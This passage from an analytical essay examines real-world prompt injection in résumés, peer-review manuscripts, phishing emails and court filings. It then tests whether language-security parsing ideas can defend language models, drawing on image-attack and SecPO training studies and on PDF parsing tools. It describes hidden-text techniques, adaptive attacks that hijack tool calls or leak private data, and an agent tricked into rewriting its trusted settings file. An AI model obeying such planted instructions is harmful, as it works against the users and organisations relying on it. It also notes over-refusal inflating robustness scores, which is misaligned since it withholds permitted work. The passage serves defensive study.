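A larger problem is that Duke's summary of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the 1% as the share of résumés with hidden instructions. In the paper, more than 90% of the flagged résumés had hidden professional content and no instructions. This content was most often a list of skills, but some applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

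Among the flagged résumés, 9.5% in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one contained instructions to a model. That comes to 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, but these figures are approximate because a language model did the sorting. Most of the instructions combined several simple tricks, and none used the optimised strings of characters found in some academic attacks.

Applicants may have had good reason to prefer keywords to commands. Hiring software often sorts a résumé into fields, such as skills and education, before comparing it with the job. It may put a hidden skill in the right field but discard a command. The applicant may also have the hidden skill, which makes the text harder to classify as an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that two general-purpose detectors, which look mainly for commands, caught at most seven of 100 confirmed cases.

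The practice also predates chatbots. In the older collection, the flagged share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, when many applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The newer collection shows a similar recent decline, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the decline, but they tested neither explanation.

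Kingery nevertheless reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This probably refers to the estimated number of manipulated résumés, which can grow while their share falls if hireEZ receives many more applications. A sevenfold rise at these rates would imply roughly ten times as many résumés overall. The larger number of manipulated résumés matters to recruiters who review flagged files, but it is not evidence that applicants have become more likely to cheat.

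### Whether it helped them

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text changed any applicant's ranking. Their data did not include hiring decisions, and they did not experiment on live systems because doing so could have harmed real applicants. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, told Duke that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence for this. His colleague Tianlong Chen said some applicants may have unknowingly used templates that contained hidden text.

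Experiments suggest that hidden instructions in résumés can affect screening. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) used invented résumés and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome. With a full set of filters in place, 16.7% of the attacks still succeeded. In other controlled experiments, injection improved applicants' rankings when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. An applicant who copies a trick from a popular video may therefore gain little.

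The problem is not unique to hireEZ. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) present real examples of manipulated résumés from their work at the job site Indeed.

### Papers addressed to AI reviewers

Academic journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers give the job to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on arXiv with hidden text meant for these chatbots. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review.

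One author told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The complaint may be fair, but the text was a poor way to catch them. A request for praise produces what looks like an ordinary favourable review, so it helps the author without exposing the reviewer. Hidden text meant to catch reviewers should instead make the AI include something an editor can recognise, such as an odd phrase.

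The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in July 2025 by calling hidden requests for favourable reviews scientific misconduct, even though it had barred reviewers from using language models to write reviews. In 2026 ICML put its own hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, asking any model that read them to include particular phrases. It then rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had agreed to review without AI and were caught using it. Like the teacher's watermark, this was an indirect prompt injection. It is a rare case in which whoever planted the instructions could count at least some of the successes.

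It is less clear whether the hidden text found in real papers worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction from a real preprint on a language model. The model's review included criticism despite the instruction to leave it out, and the model gave the paper a very high rating even without the hidden text. Researchers have had more success with instructions they designed themselves. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written reviews, summarises a study of 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of reviews.

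*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant. It also reports that, in one experiment, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Authors can therefore influence an AI reviewer using only visible text, and a search for hidden text would not detect this.

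### Phishing emails for two readers

On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, which security software may be unable to inspect. If the recipient overlooked the email, its hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

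Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to include in its summary a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. This resembles the invoice example from the first section, but here the attacker relies on an employee to make the payment. Mascellino does not report that anyone paid, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Another Barracuda report, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026), describes more than a million phishing emails that used "text salting" to mislead AI security software. Salting usually means adding filler that makes a message harder to classify, so these emails may not have contained hidden instructions. One campaign can also send many copies of the same message, and the total doesn't show how many got through.

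Hidden instructions may also target the AI model in security software. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes an email that warned people about an expiring password and contained hidden text apparently meant for automated security analysis. Such an attack can work even if the recipient does not use an AI assistant.

### Court filings

The most fully documented case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a lawsuit in Connecticut. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed a motion on July 24, 2026, containing tiny white text on a white background. In that text, he instructed any AI model reading the motion to agree with him and work towards reversing a decision by the chief clerk.

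The court found the hidden text without special software. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the document. 404 Media, which published the article, then downloaded the filings and also found the text. After the judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered Elliott to explain himself, Elliott hid more messages, mostly jokes, in later filings.

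Elliott said he was auditing the court to see whether AI was reading his filings. This defence has the same weakness as the one about lazy reviewers, because an audit did not require text asking for a decision in his favour. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's decision of August 6. Spader did not believe the explanation. He wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and let the lawsuit continue on paper.

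Spader cited a similar decision from Brazil, where an AI tool had caught the attempt. The AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces a court's account of how Galileu, a tool used in Brazil's labour courts, flagged a petition and alerted the judge. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes another case, in July, in which Galileu detected hidden text from a lawyer in Salvador. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer 5,000 reais on October 1 for using prompt injection.

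These cases are a biased sample because courts punish only the attempts they discover. If no one noticed that hidden text had improved a summary a judge relied on, there might be no ruling about it. The Brazilian cases show that Galileu can catch some hidden instructions, but not what share it catches.

### Why the counts do not measure harm

Investigators' findings depend partly on their search methods. The résumé study's first detector searches for text that a person can't easily see, so it could miss a font that displays one word and stores another. Most people may use the simple methods seen in these cases, but those methods are also the easiest to detect. Someone who left less white space than Elliott, for example, might have escaped notice.

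Even a complete count of hidden instructions would not show how many worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) came closer to measuring this by testing models on instructions from live web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the pages as plain text, and was lower when the input preserved the pages' structure. Li's crafted documents, which contained falsehoods instead of commands, succeeded far more often. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but both results are consistent with applicants' preference for keywords.

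A model that obeys a hidden command may still cause no harm. Suppose people circulate 1,000 files with hidden commands, half reach a model, the model obeys 8% of those, and one in ten of the resulting outputs changes a decision. Only four of the 1,000 files would then change a decision. These proportions are invented, apart from the 8%, but they show how many attempts could produce few successes. Even one success could be serious if it redirected a large payment.

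### Different motives need different defences

Applicants, authors and litigants who hide instructions in documents want a favourable judgement. The model can give them one without using any tools, so limiting its tools offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues make this point about résumé screening, where the attack takes place entirely in the model's input and output. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page is more useful because it can catch hidden keywords as well as commands. The person making the final decision should also look at the document itself, since the hidden text may have influenced the model's summary.

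Job applicants, authors and lawyers who hide instructions in documents usually have to give their names, so the threat of punishment can deter them. An applicant can lose a job offer, an author can lose a publication and a lawyer can face a fine. Anonymous criminals have less reason to fear punishment, and if one mass emailing fails, they can send another.

Criminals usually want money or data, so limits on what an agent can do, such as preventing it from sending email or changing payment details, matter more against them. Barracuda recommends removing hidden content before a model reads it and requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. But approval offers little protection if the employee relies on the same assistant's summary, as in the invoice email. The employee should confirm new payment details with the supplier, using a phone number the company already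 has.

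## Whether a language model can be treated as a parser

An agent's model acts somewhat like a parser when it reads the text of an invoice and writes a tool call that names a payee and an amount. If the model is a kind of parser, designers could protect it as LangSec recommends, by defining which inputs are valid and rejecting the rest before anything acts on them.

That advice depends on four premises. They mostly hold for the software that opens and converts files, but not for the model that receives the result.

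| Premise | File-handling code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can specify the valid inputs | Yes for many formats, with difficulty for PDF | Only trivially, because any text is valid |
| A recogniser can decide whether an input is valid | Yes, if the format is simple enough | No, because there is no useful specification to check against |
| Accepted input triggers only specified behaviour | Yes, apart from bugs that programmers can fix | No, because text is supposed to change what the model does |
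| Two readers can be made equivalent | Often, for example by sharing a parser | Not when one of the readers is a person |

### Which inputs are valid

The PNG standard determines whether a file is a valid PNG, regardless of who sent it or what the recipient plans to do with it. A model also has an input language, but it isn't a useful one because it excludes almost nothing. The tokenizer converts any string into tokens, so every text within the length limit is valid. A grammar for this language would be at the simplest level of Chomsky's hierarchy.

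Designers want to exclude text that would make the agent act against its user. A grammar can't identify such text, because the same sentence may be harmless in one task and an attack in another. For example, a document may tell the reader to send a completed bank details form to a certain address. This is part of the job if it appears in a staff handbook that a new employee has asked the agent to follow, but it may be an attempt at theft if it appears in a file from a stranger. Whether the sentence is valid depends on what the user asked for and who has the authority to instruct the agent, neither of which can be determined from the file.

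The second premise fails mainly because the first does, and not because of LangSec's theorems about undecidable problems. A model does a finite amount of calculation for each token, and services limit the length of a response, so every response ends. Anyone can therefore find out how a model responds to a particular file by running the model on it. They still have to judge whether the response is what the user wanted, and the result is little help in predicting the response to the next file. Undecidability becomes relevant when an agent can write and run its own programs, but the second premise already fails for models that can't.

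A developer could train a second model to accept or reject files, but nobody could say exactly which inputs it accepts. LangSec's supporters object to handwritten input checks for the same reason, but a programmer can usually work out what such a check accepts by reading its code. Nobody can yet do that with the billions of numbers in a large model.

### No counterpart to a parameterised query

The third premise is that accepted input triggers only specified behaviour. A PDF extractor has a narrow job, and if a valid file makes it delete a folder, a programmer can find and fix the bug. A model that changes its behaviour in response to text, however, may be doing what its user wants, as when someone attaches a style guide and asks the agent to follow it.

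David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. Both attacks seem to involve the same confusion of data with instructions.

When a customer searches a shop's website for a product name, a carelessly written program pastes the name into a query and sends the whole query to the database, which has no way to separate the customer's words from the programmer's. A parameterised query solves this problem by leaving a blank for the name. The database works out the query's structure from the version with the blank and treats whatever the customer typed only as a value to fill it, so the text cannot change the structure.

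A language model has no separate field for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote each part. Developers can label a document as data or train the model to give it less authority, but David C describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, as strings of bits. Attackers exploited this for years, until designers added rules about which parts of memory may run as code. The lack of a natural boundary between instructions and data in a language model therefore doesn't prove that nobody can build one. But a processor enforces its rules whatever the data contains, and current models have no comparable check on the text they read.

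The description of the NeurIPS 2026 workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security* treats it as an open question whether such weaknesses are inherent in language models or result from particular design choices. That position seems safer, since David C explains how current models work but does not prove that every possible model must work the same way. David C also hedges the prediction, saying there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

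David C prefers to think of a model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can do the same for a model. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a complete fix. Blocking known attack phrases works poorly because attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

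SQL injection also shows the harm in acting late. According to David C, attackers first used it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, so the same thing could happen with prompt injection, this time without a simple fix.

### The sixth problem in a five-problem quiz

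A small experiment in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows that separating data from instructions can be hard even when a model attempts it. The experiment used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's extractable text also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and requests addressed to AI models, including one for the model's provider and version.

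Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet, without mentioning hidden text. With the ordinary version, both assistants answered only what was on the page. With the altered one, neither gave its identity or carried out a hidden request involving a cryptographic signature. The hidden text also reversed the order of two visible questions, but both kept the printed order. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as document content, not as instructions. Yet both assistants noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and solved it anyway.

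Each assistant ran only once in each condition, so the evidence is four answer sheets. They show that this behaviour can occur, but not how often.

The behaviour was mild and perhaps helpful. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and both assistants disclosed the extra problem. In Li's tests of false information, an answer that flagged the discrepancy did not count as a successful attack. By that standard, both assistants resisted this attack.

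The five printed problems are also instructions in the file, each to simplify or solve something, and the user wanted the assistants to follow them. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the file would have returned a blank answer sheet. To complete the quiz, an assistant has to decide which instructions belong to it, and calling the whole file "data" does not identify them.

An unwanted algebra answer is easy to delete, but an agent's actions can be harder to undo. If a file lists five bills on the page and a sixth only in the extracted text, an agent that pays all six before mentioning the discrepancy has warned the user too late to stop the payment.

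### When both readers see the same words

The fourth premise is that designers can make two readers equivalent. Android's developers did this by using one parser for two jobs. But a person and a model cannot share a parser. Even the same model may behave differently in two products, as Claude Sonnet did in the Ghostcommit tests.

A model can obey an attacker's text that everyone can read, so equivalence would not be enough. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with images of documents. The researchers added text for the model to each image, which came with an ordinary question from the user. They used 100 tasks to test whether the text could make the model reveal private details about a user, and 100 to test whether it could make the model call a particular tool. A tool call with even one wrong detail counted as a failure.

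| Model | Tool calls, best earlier attack | Tool calls, new attack | Private details, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |

The earlier attacks were even less successful at obtaining private details, reaching at most 1% on these three models.

The new attack did better partly because it could make up to 1,600 attempts per task and use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, which the earlier attacks did not do. Without this search, it succeeded in 4% of the tool-call tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5. The attack is also less effective when the attacker cannot query the target model. Images the researchers developed using Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 20% of tasks.

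The added text was readable, so it would count as a hidden instruction only if the user never looked at the image. When the researchers lowered its contrast until it nearly blended into the page, the tool-call attack stopped working on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but still succeeded in 77% of tasks on Gemini. In the main tests, a person and a model could have read the same words in the image but responded differently. A person would probably see an odd line of text in a document, whereas the model often treated it as something to act on.

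Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that earlier image attacks may have done so badly because models receive less training in following instructions from images than from text. The models can read the words in a picture but may tend to treat them as data. The researchers did not test this guess. If it is right, models have a partial boundary between instructions and data that nobody deliberately built, and training them to follow written instructions in screenshots could weaken it.

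The researchers also tried stating the boundary in an added instruction to the models, either to treat all text in images as data or to use a tool only when the user's current message explicitly asked for it. The table shows how often the tool-call attack still worked.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
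| Use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |

Telling a model to treat images as data helped a lot on two models but only a little on the third. A parameterised query, by contrast, does not depend on how reliably a particular database follows an instruction to treat input as data. The results may also overstate how well the instructions work, because the researchers reused images they had developed against the unprotected models and did not test an attacker who adapted to the instructions.

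The set-up may also have made the attack easier. The researchers put each image in the user's message, so the model had no formal sign that the image came from someone else. They expect the attack to work less well if the image arrives through a tool call, because OpenAI trains its models to give tool results less authority than the user's words.

### Training a model to separate data from instructions

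The strongest reply to the NCSC's argument is that a model can learn the separation well enough, even if nothing enforces it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this case in *SecPO*, with experiments published in October. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of both this paper and *Repeat-After-Me*.

Their method starts from a description of an ideal model. Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection added. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original, undefended model gives the response y to x. An ideal model π* would satisfy, for every response y:

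π*(y | x′) = π₀(y | x)

The ideal model responds to the altered input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one, so it ignores the injection and remains just as useful. Nobody has such a model, but the researchers can calculate the original model's response to the clean input during training because they add the injections themselves and still have the clean versions.

Each training example pairs a good response g, which answers the user, with a bad response b, which follows the injection. Training increases this quantity for the new model π:

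m = β log [π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x)] − β log [π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x)]

The value of m rises as the new model becomes more likely to give g and less likely to give b. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to its reference. Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence of this kind, uses almost the same formula but compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on x′. The original model often obeys injections, so this comparison pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that training should remove. SecPO instead compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the clean input.

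The other change was to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, an automated attacker made 240 attempts, and the model trained on the most effective one. The researchers did this with a small model, then reused the examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model. The table gives attack success rates for three versions of the larger model.

| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
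|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Text tasks, adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Agent tasks, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Agent tasks, adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Images, adaptive attack on tool calls | 96.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |

The agent tests with fixed attacks used 1,838 cases from one benchmark. The adaptive agent tests used 80 cases from another, so the 8.8% is seven successful attacks. The adaptive attacks in the table all differed from the one used in training, so the model's resistance was not limited to that attack. The model also did about as well as the original model on ordinary tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

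The image result is the most surprising because the defensive training used only text. Chen, Peng and colleagues used the attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, with up to 1,600 attempts per task, and it failed every time on all three of its goals. If each goal had 100 tasks, as in the earlier study, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Even so, a fall from at least 77% to at most a few percent is large, and suggests that the model learned something broader than how to spot suspicious sentences. The test does not cover wordless patches because the attack works by adding text to the image.

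Chen, Peng and colleagues say their work weakens the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. They also point out that sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate a program from the rest of a computer, have failed too. Their results are strong evidence against dismissing training as a defence. But David C listed this kind of training as a way to reduce the risk, and the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% is consistent with that. The researchers do not consider prompt injection solved.

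Chen, Peng and colleagues trained the model to disregard injected content, but their method assumes that the software correctly marks which parts of the model's input are trusted. That is often easy with an email from a stranger, but harder with Howard's quiz, where the same file contained both the problems the user wanted solved and a hidden one. They say it is still an open problem to make a model reliably follow an instruction in a file only when it is consistent with the user's request. Howard's assistants faced a version of that problem.

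An attacker can also change the contents of a file that is labeled as trusted. In a simulation of the agent OpenClaw, Chen, Tsai and colleagues used a message and an image to make the agent overwrite one of its settings files. The attack worked in 90% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and in all of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenClaw loads that file as trusted instructions whenever it starts, so a model that always obeyed the trust labels would then follow the attacker's text.

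The attacks that still worked on the SecPO model often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the tests also required some new code, which the agent wrote and ran. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in the larger agent benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed the attack.

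### What a low attack rate guarantees

AI companies publish results on prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, but figures for slightly older models give an idea of recent performance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in an August update. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. That implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

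These are good results, but they are a different kind of evidence from a recogniser's guarantee. If a recogniser provably accepts only the strings in a language L, the proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. An attack success rate is an average over only the attacks tested. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

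An attacker can choose a stronger-than-average attack and try more than once. If each attempt has a 2.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because several may fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Against Meta-SecAlign, for example, 2.9% of fixed attacks on the text tasks succeeded, compared with 93.7% of adaptive ones.

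The rate also depends heavily on the test. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured a 20.8% success rate against GPT-5.5 on their larger agent benchmark. The image attack reached 47% on the same model when the goal was a tool call and 99% when the goal was private information. A model has no single true injection rate independent of the attacks, tasks and permissions tested.

A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much, and an agent that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 42 of 60 harmless tasks in one benchmark, compared with 50 for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals were an important reason. A recogniser that rejected every file would also block every attack, but a reader can at least tell from a written grammar which harmless files will be rejected.

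The comparison can be unfair to models, because most file-handling code has no proof behind it either. LangSec's guarantee applies only when someone has written a grammar and the program follows it, and many programs in daily use meet neither condition. But a programmer who fixes a parser bug can usually show that the faulty input no longer causes harm and explain why similar inputs won't either. Retraining makes a model less likely to obey similar attacks, but developers have to measure the improvement, and measure it again when they release a new version.

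Low failure rates are still valuable, especially when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. A 3% failure rate might be acceptable for an agent that can only sort newsletters. It would be much harder to accept for one that pays suppliers, since criminals could keep sending it invoices until one worked. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may not be a good place to use a language model.

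Injection rates also don't count cases where false information misleads the model, such as the wrong total in the invoice example. A model that ignored every injected command would still pay $48,000 if that was the only total it received. Chen, Peng and colleagues expect attackers to use misleading information more, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install harmful software. They note that people can be deceived in a similar way, which makes it harder to specify what the model should do.

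## Strict parsing before and after the model

Software can strictly parse a file before extracting its text, and a tool call before executing it, because both have a definite structure. Once the text has reached the model, however, no grammar can separate a harmless sentence from a dangerous one.

### What a strict PDF parser would need

Programmers sometimes use "strict" in a weak sense. According to PyPDF2's *Robustness and strict=False*, the PDF library stops with an error in strict mode when a file breaks the specification. With strict mode off, it logs a warning and tries to continue. In both modes, it accepts whatever the full standard allows.

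Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, asks for much more, starting with a machine-readable model that describes the format down to the individual bits, including the metadata. The model has to declare every relationship that later software will rely on, for example that a field's length matches the length given in the file. As in LangSec's general advice, a tool then generates the parser from the model, and the parser rejects any input that deviates from it.

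PDF has thousands of interacting rules, so a practical attempt at strict parsing has to begin with a smaller format. In 2015 ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, started work on Caradoc, a tool that accepts only a restricted subset of PDF. It checks a file's syntax, the type of each object, the references between objects and the drawing instructions. Endignoux and Levillain (2017) write in *caradoc* that if a file fits the subset, all PDF readers will very probably find the same structure in it. They tried the tool on 10,000 PDFs from random web searches, first as downloaded and then after Caradoc had rewritten them in a more regular form.

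| Result | Original files | Rewritten files |
|---|---|---|
| Caradoc could read the file | 1,465 | 9,829 |
| All objects had valid types | 548 | 2,105 |
| The file passed every check | 457 | 1,891 |

Fewer than one file in twenty passed in its original form. Most of the others were probably not damaged, because the strict parser rejects some very common features. According to Endignoux and Levillain's slides, 65% of the files contained incremental updates, where a program saves changes by adding them to the end of the file, and 37% contained compressed objects.

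Rewriting the files first raised the pass rate to 19%. Caradoc also didn't yet support all of PDF's object types, and only 1,575 of the rewritten files had a definite type error. But the rewriting depends on a second, more lenient parser, so the strict check applies to that parser's interpretation of the file, which may differ from how another program reads the original. ANSSI no longer releases new versions of Caradoc, and its repository has been read-only since September 2018.

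### SafeDocs, Arlington and PDF/A

The largest attempt to make PDF suitable for strict parsing was Safe Documents (SafeDocs), a programme that the American military research agency DARPA began in 2018. Bratus managed the programme, which was due to end in 2023. Its researchers built tools that generate parsers from descriptions of a format, and defined simpler subsets of existing formats. DARPA (2023) reports that generating tests and parsers automatically cut the work from three years to one day, but does not say what it compared.

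SafeDocs also improved the PDF standard. By June 2023 its participants had filed 117 edits to remove ambiguities, and ISO, which publishes the standard, had approved solutions for 88. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one ambiguity, dating from the first PDF specification in 1993, about images placed directly among a page's drawing instructions. It could make two viewers show completely different pictures. Resolving such ambiguities removes a source of parser differentials, but it doesn't make existing software follow the standard. DARPA cites research suggesting that most PDF programs follow an unofficial standard, set by the faulty files that other programs tolerate.

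The programme's most lasting product is probably the Arlington PDF Model, a free set of tables that lists the objects a PDF can contain, the entries each object can have and the rules connecting them. *SafeDocs’ latest research into securing PDF* (PDF Association, 2021) reported that the model covered 514 objects and more than 5,000 rules. Developers still use it. *Validate PDFs Against the Arlington PDF Model with JPedal* (September 2026) announced that the software company IDRsolutions' PDF tool could now check files against the model.

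Arlington is not a complete grammar for PDF. The PDF Association says in *Arlington PDF Model* that developers should use it together with the written standard. PDF also lets companies add private entries, as the association's *Arlington PDF Model Notes* explain, so a checker that rejected everything missing from Arlington's tables would reject some legitimate files.

PDF/A, an ISO standard for long-term archiving, is the restricted subset of PDF that ordinary organisations are most likely to encounter. BCS IRSG, the information retrieval group of the British Computer Society, names veraPDF as a tool that checks files against the standard. The software company BFO (2022) credits PDF/A with tightening the rules for creating PDFs, a format not designed for verification. With a smaller format and a program that tests for it, PDF/A therefore provides much of what LangSec requires. But its purpose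 is preservation, and a certificate of conformance is not in itself evidence that the text a program extracts matches what the page shows.

### Valid files with two readings

Liu and Ming started from the Arlington PDF Model, a precise account of what PDF permits, when they searched for gaps between the page and the extracted text. It was a good guide to where two correct programs can interpret the same file differently.

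Six of the 25 gaps in Liu and Ming's catalogue depend on a font with a missing entry, and a strict parser could reject such fonts. Two more involve fonts with no table of characters, and a subset of the standard could require that table. The other 17 use features that the standard permits, so enforcing the standard would not stop them.

A narrower subset could also ban some of those features, such as text that the viewer doesn't draw. It could ban replacement text too, but that would make some documents harder for blind readers to use. It couldn't sensibly ban character tables, because extractors need them, even though a table can be false. For example, a font might draw the shape "4" for a code that its table lists as "9". A grammar can require the table to exist and every entry to name a real character, but it can't check whether an entry matches the shape a person sees.

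Bratus's principles would make such a file invalid. Bratus writes that when two pieces of supporting data affect how software processes a message, their values must agree, so that the message cannot have conflicting interpretations. That rule is hard to express here. A strict parser can compare a field's length with its stated length in a line of code, but to check that the drawings on a page match the characters in its text, it would have to render the page and recognise what was on it, which goes well beyond a grammar for the file.

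Liu and Ming want the software that passes documents to a model to decide which differences between page and text are legitimate and to block any that nobody has checked. They think a lasting solution needs either tighter wording in the PDF standard or a check at the point where the text enters the AI system. If an invoice had one total on the page and another in the text, tighter wording would settle who was at fault, but a company would still need the check to detect the mismatch.

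### The cost of a quick check

Looking for the features that make a mismatch possible takes less computation than establishing whether there is one. Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for these features in a file's objects, drawing instructions and fonts, without rendering the page or searching for particular words.

The scanner averaged less than 0.3 seconds per file on a collection of 4,722 academic papers. Rendering the pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds per file on the same computer. At those speeds, one computer processing the papers one at a time would need less than 24 minutes for the scan and more than 26 hours for the OCR.

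Liu and Ming also ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web. They treated both collections as harmless, so the figures in the table approximate the false alarm rate.

| Reason for the warning | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Text present but not shown | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Changed reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Fonts decoded differently | 0.24% | 6.81% |

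Warnings about replaced text are rare enough to act on. A company could set aside every file that triggered one and delay about one web PDF in 200. Reading-order warnings are more common because ordinary documents have columns and tables. The scanner never rated any of those warnings as high-confidence.

The scanner rated every font warning as high-confidence, but Liu and Ming examined 30 of them at random and all were harmless. The software that many academics use to typeset papers often leaves out the table of characters. With a sample that small, up to about a tenth of the remaining warnings could still be harmful. But a publisher that blocked every file with a font warning would reject roughly one paper in fifteen, nearly all of them harmless. Requiring character tables would have much the same effect.

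The scanner's detection rate is harder to judge. Its rules caught all 25 gaps, but Liu and Ming tested each rule on a file they had made to contain the gap it targets. This confirms that the rules work as written, but it is weak evidence that they would catch attacks Liu and Ming had not thought of. The scanner also flagged five of seven sample files from another group's toolkit. It missed instructions in metadata and in invisible characters, which it was not designed to find. Nobody has reported how it performs against an attacker who knows its rules. Liu and Ming recommend it for choosing which files to examine more closely, not for blocking files by itself.

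### Grammars for tool calls

Designers have more control over the format of the model's output than over the format of its input. A company can't change the PDF standard, but it can define the format of its own agent's payment requests. A request might contain only a supplier number, an invoice number, a currency and an amount, in that order. A grammar for that fits on a few lines, and a very simple recogniser can enforce it.

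In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono argue for applying LangSec's methods to tool calls and structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format for another program to read. Strangers can influence what a model reads and therefore what it writes, so the program that parses its output must handle any input safely. Yet developers tend to add features to these parsers one at a time, as customers request them, and run the parsers alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker could try to make a model write something that exploits a bug in the parser.

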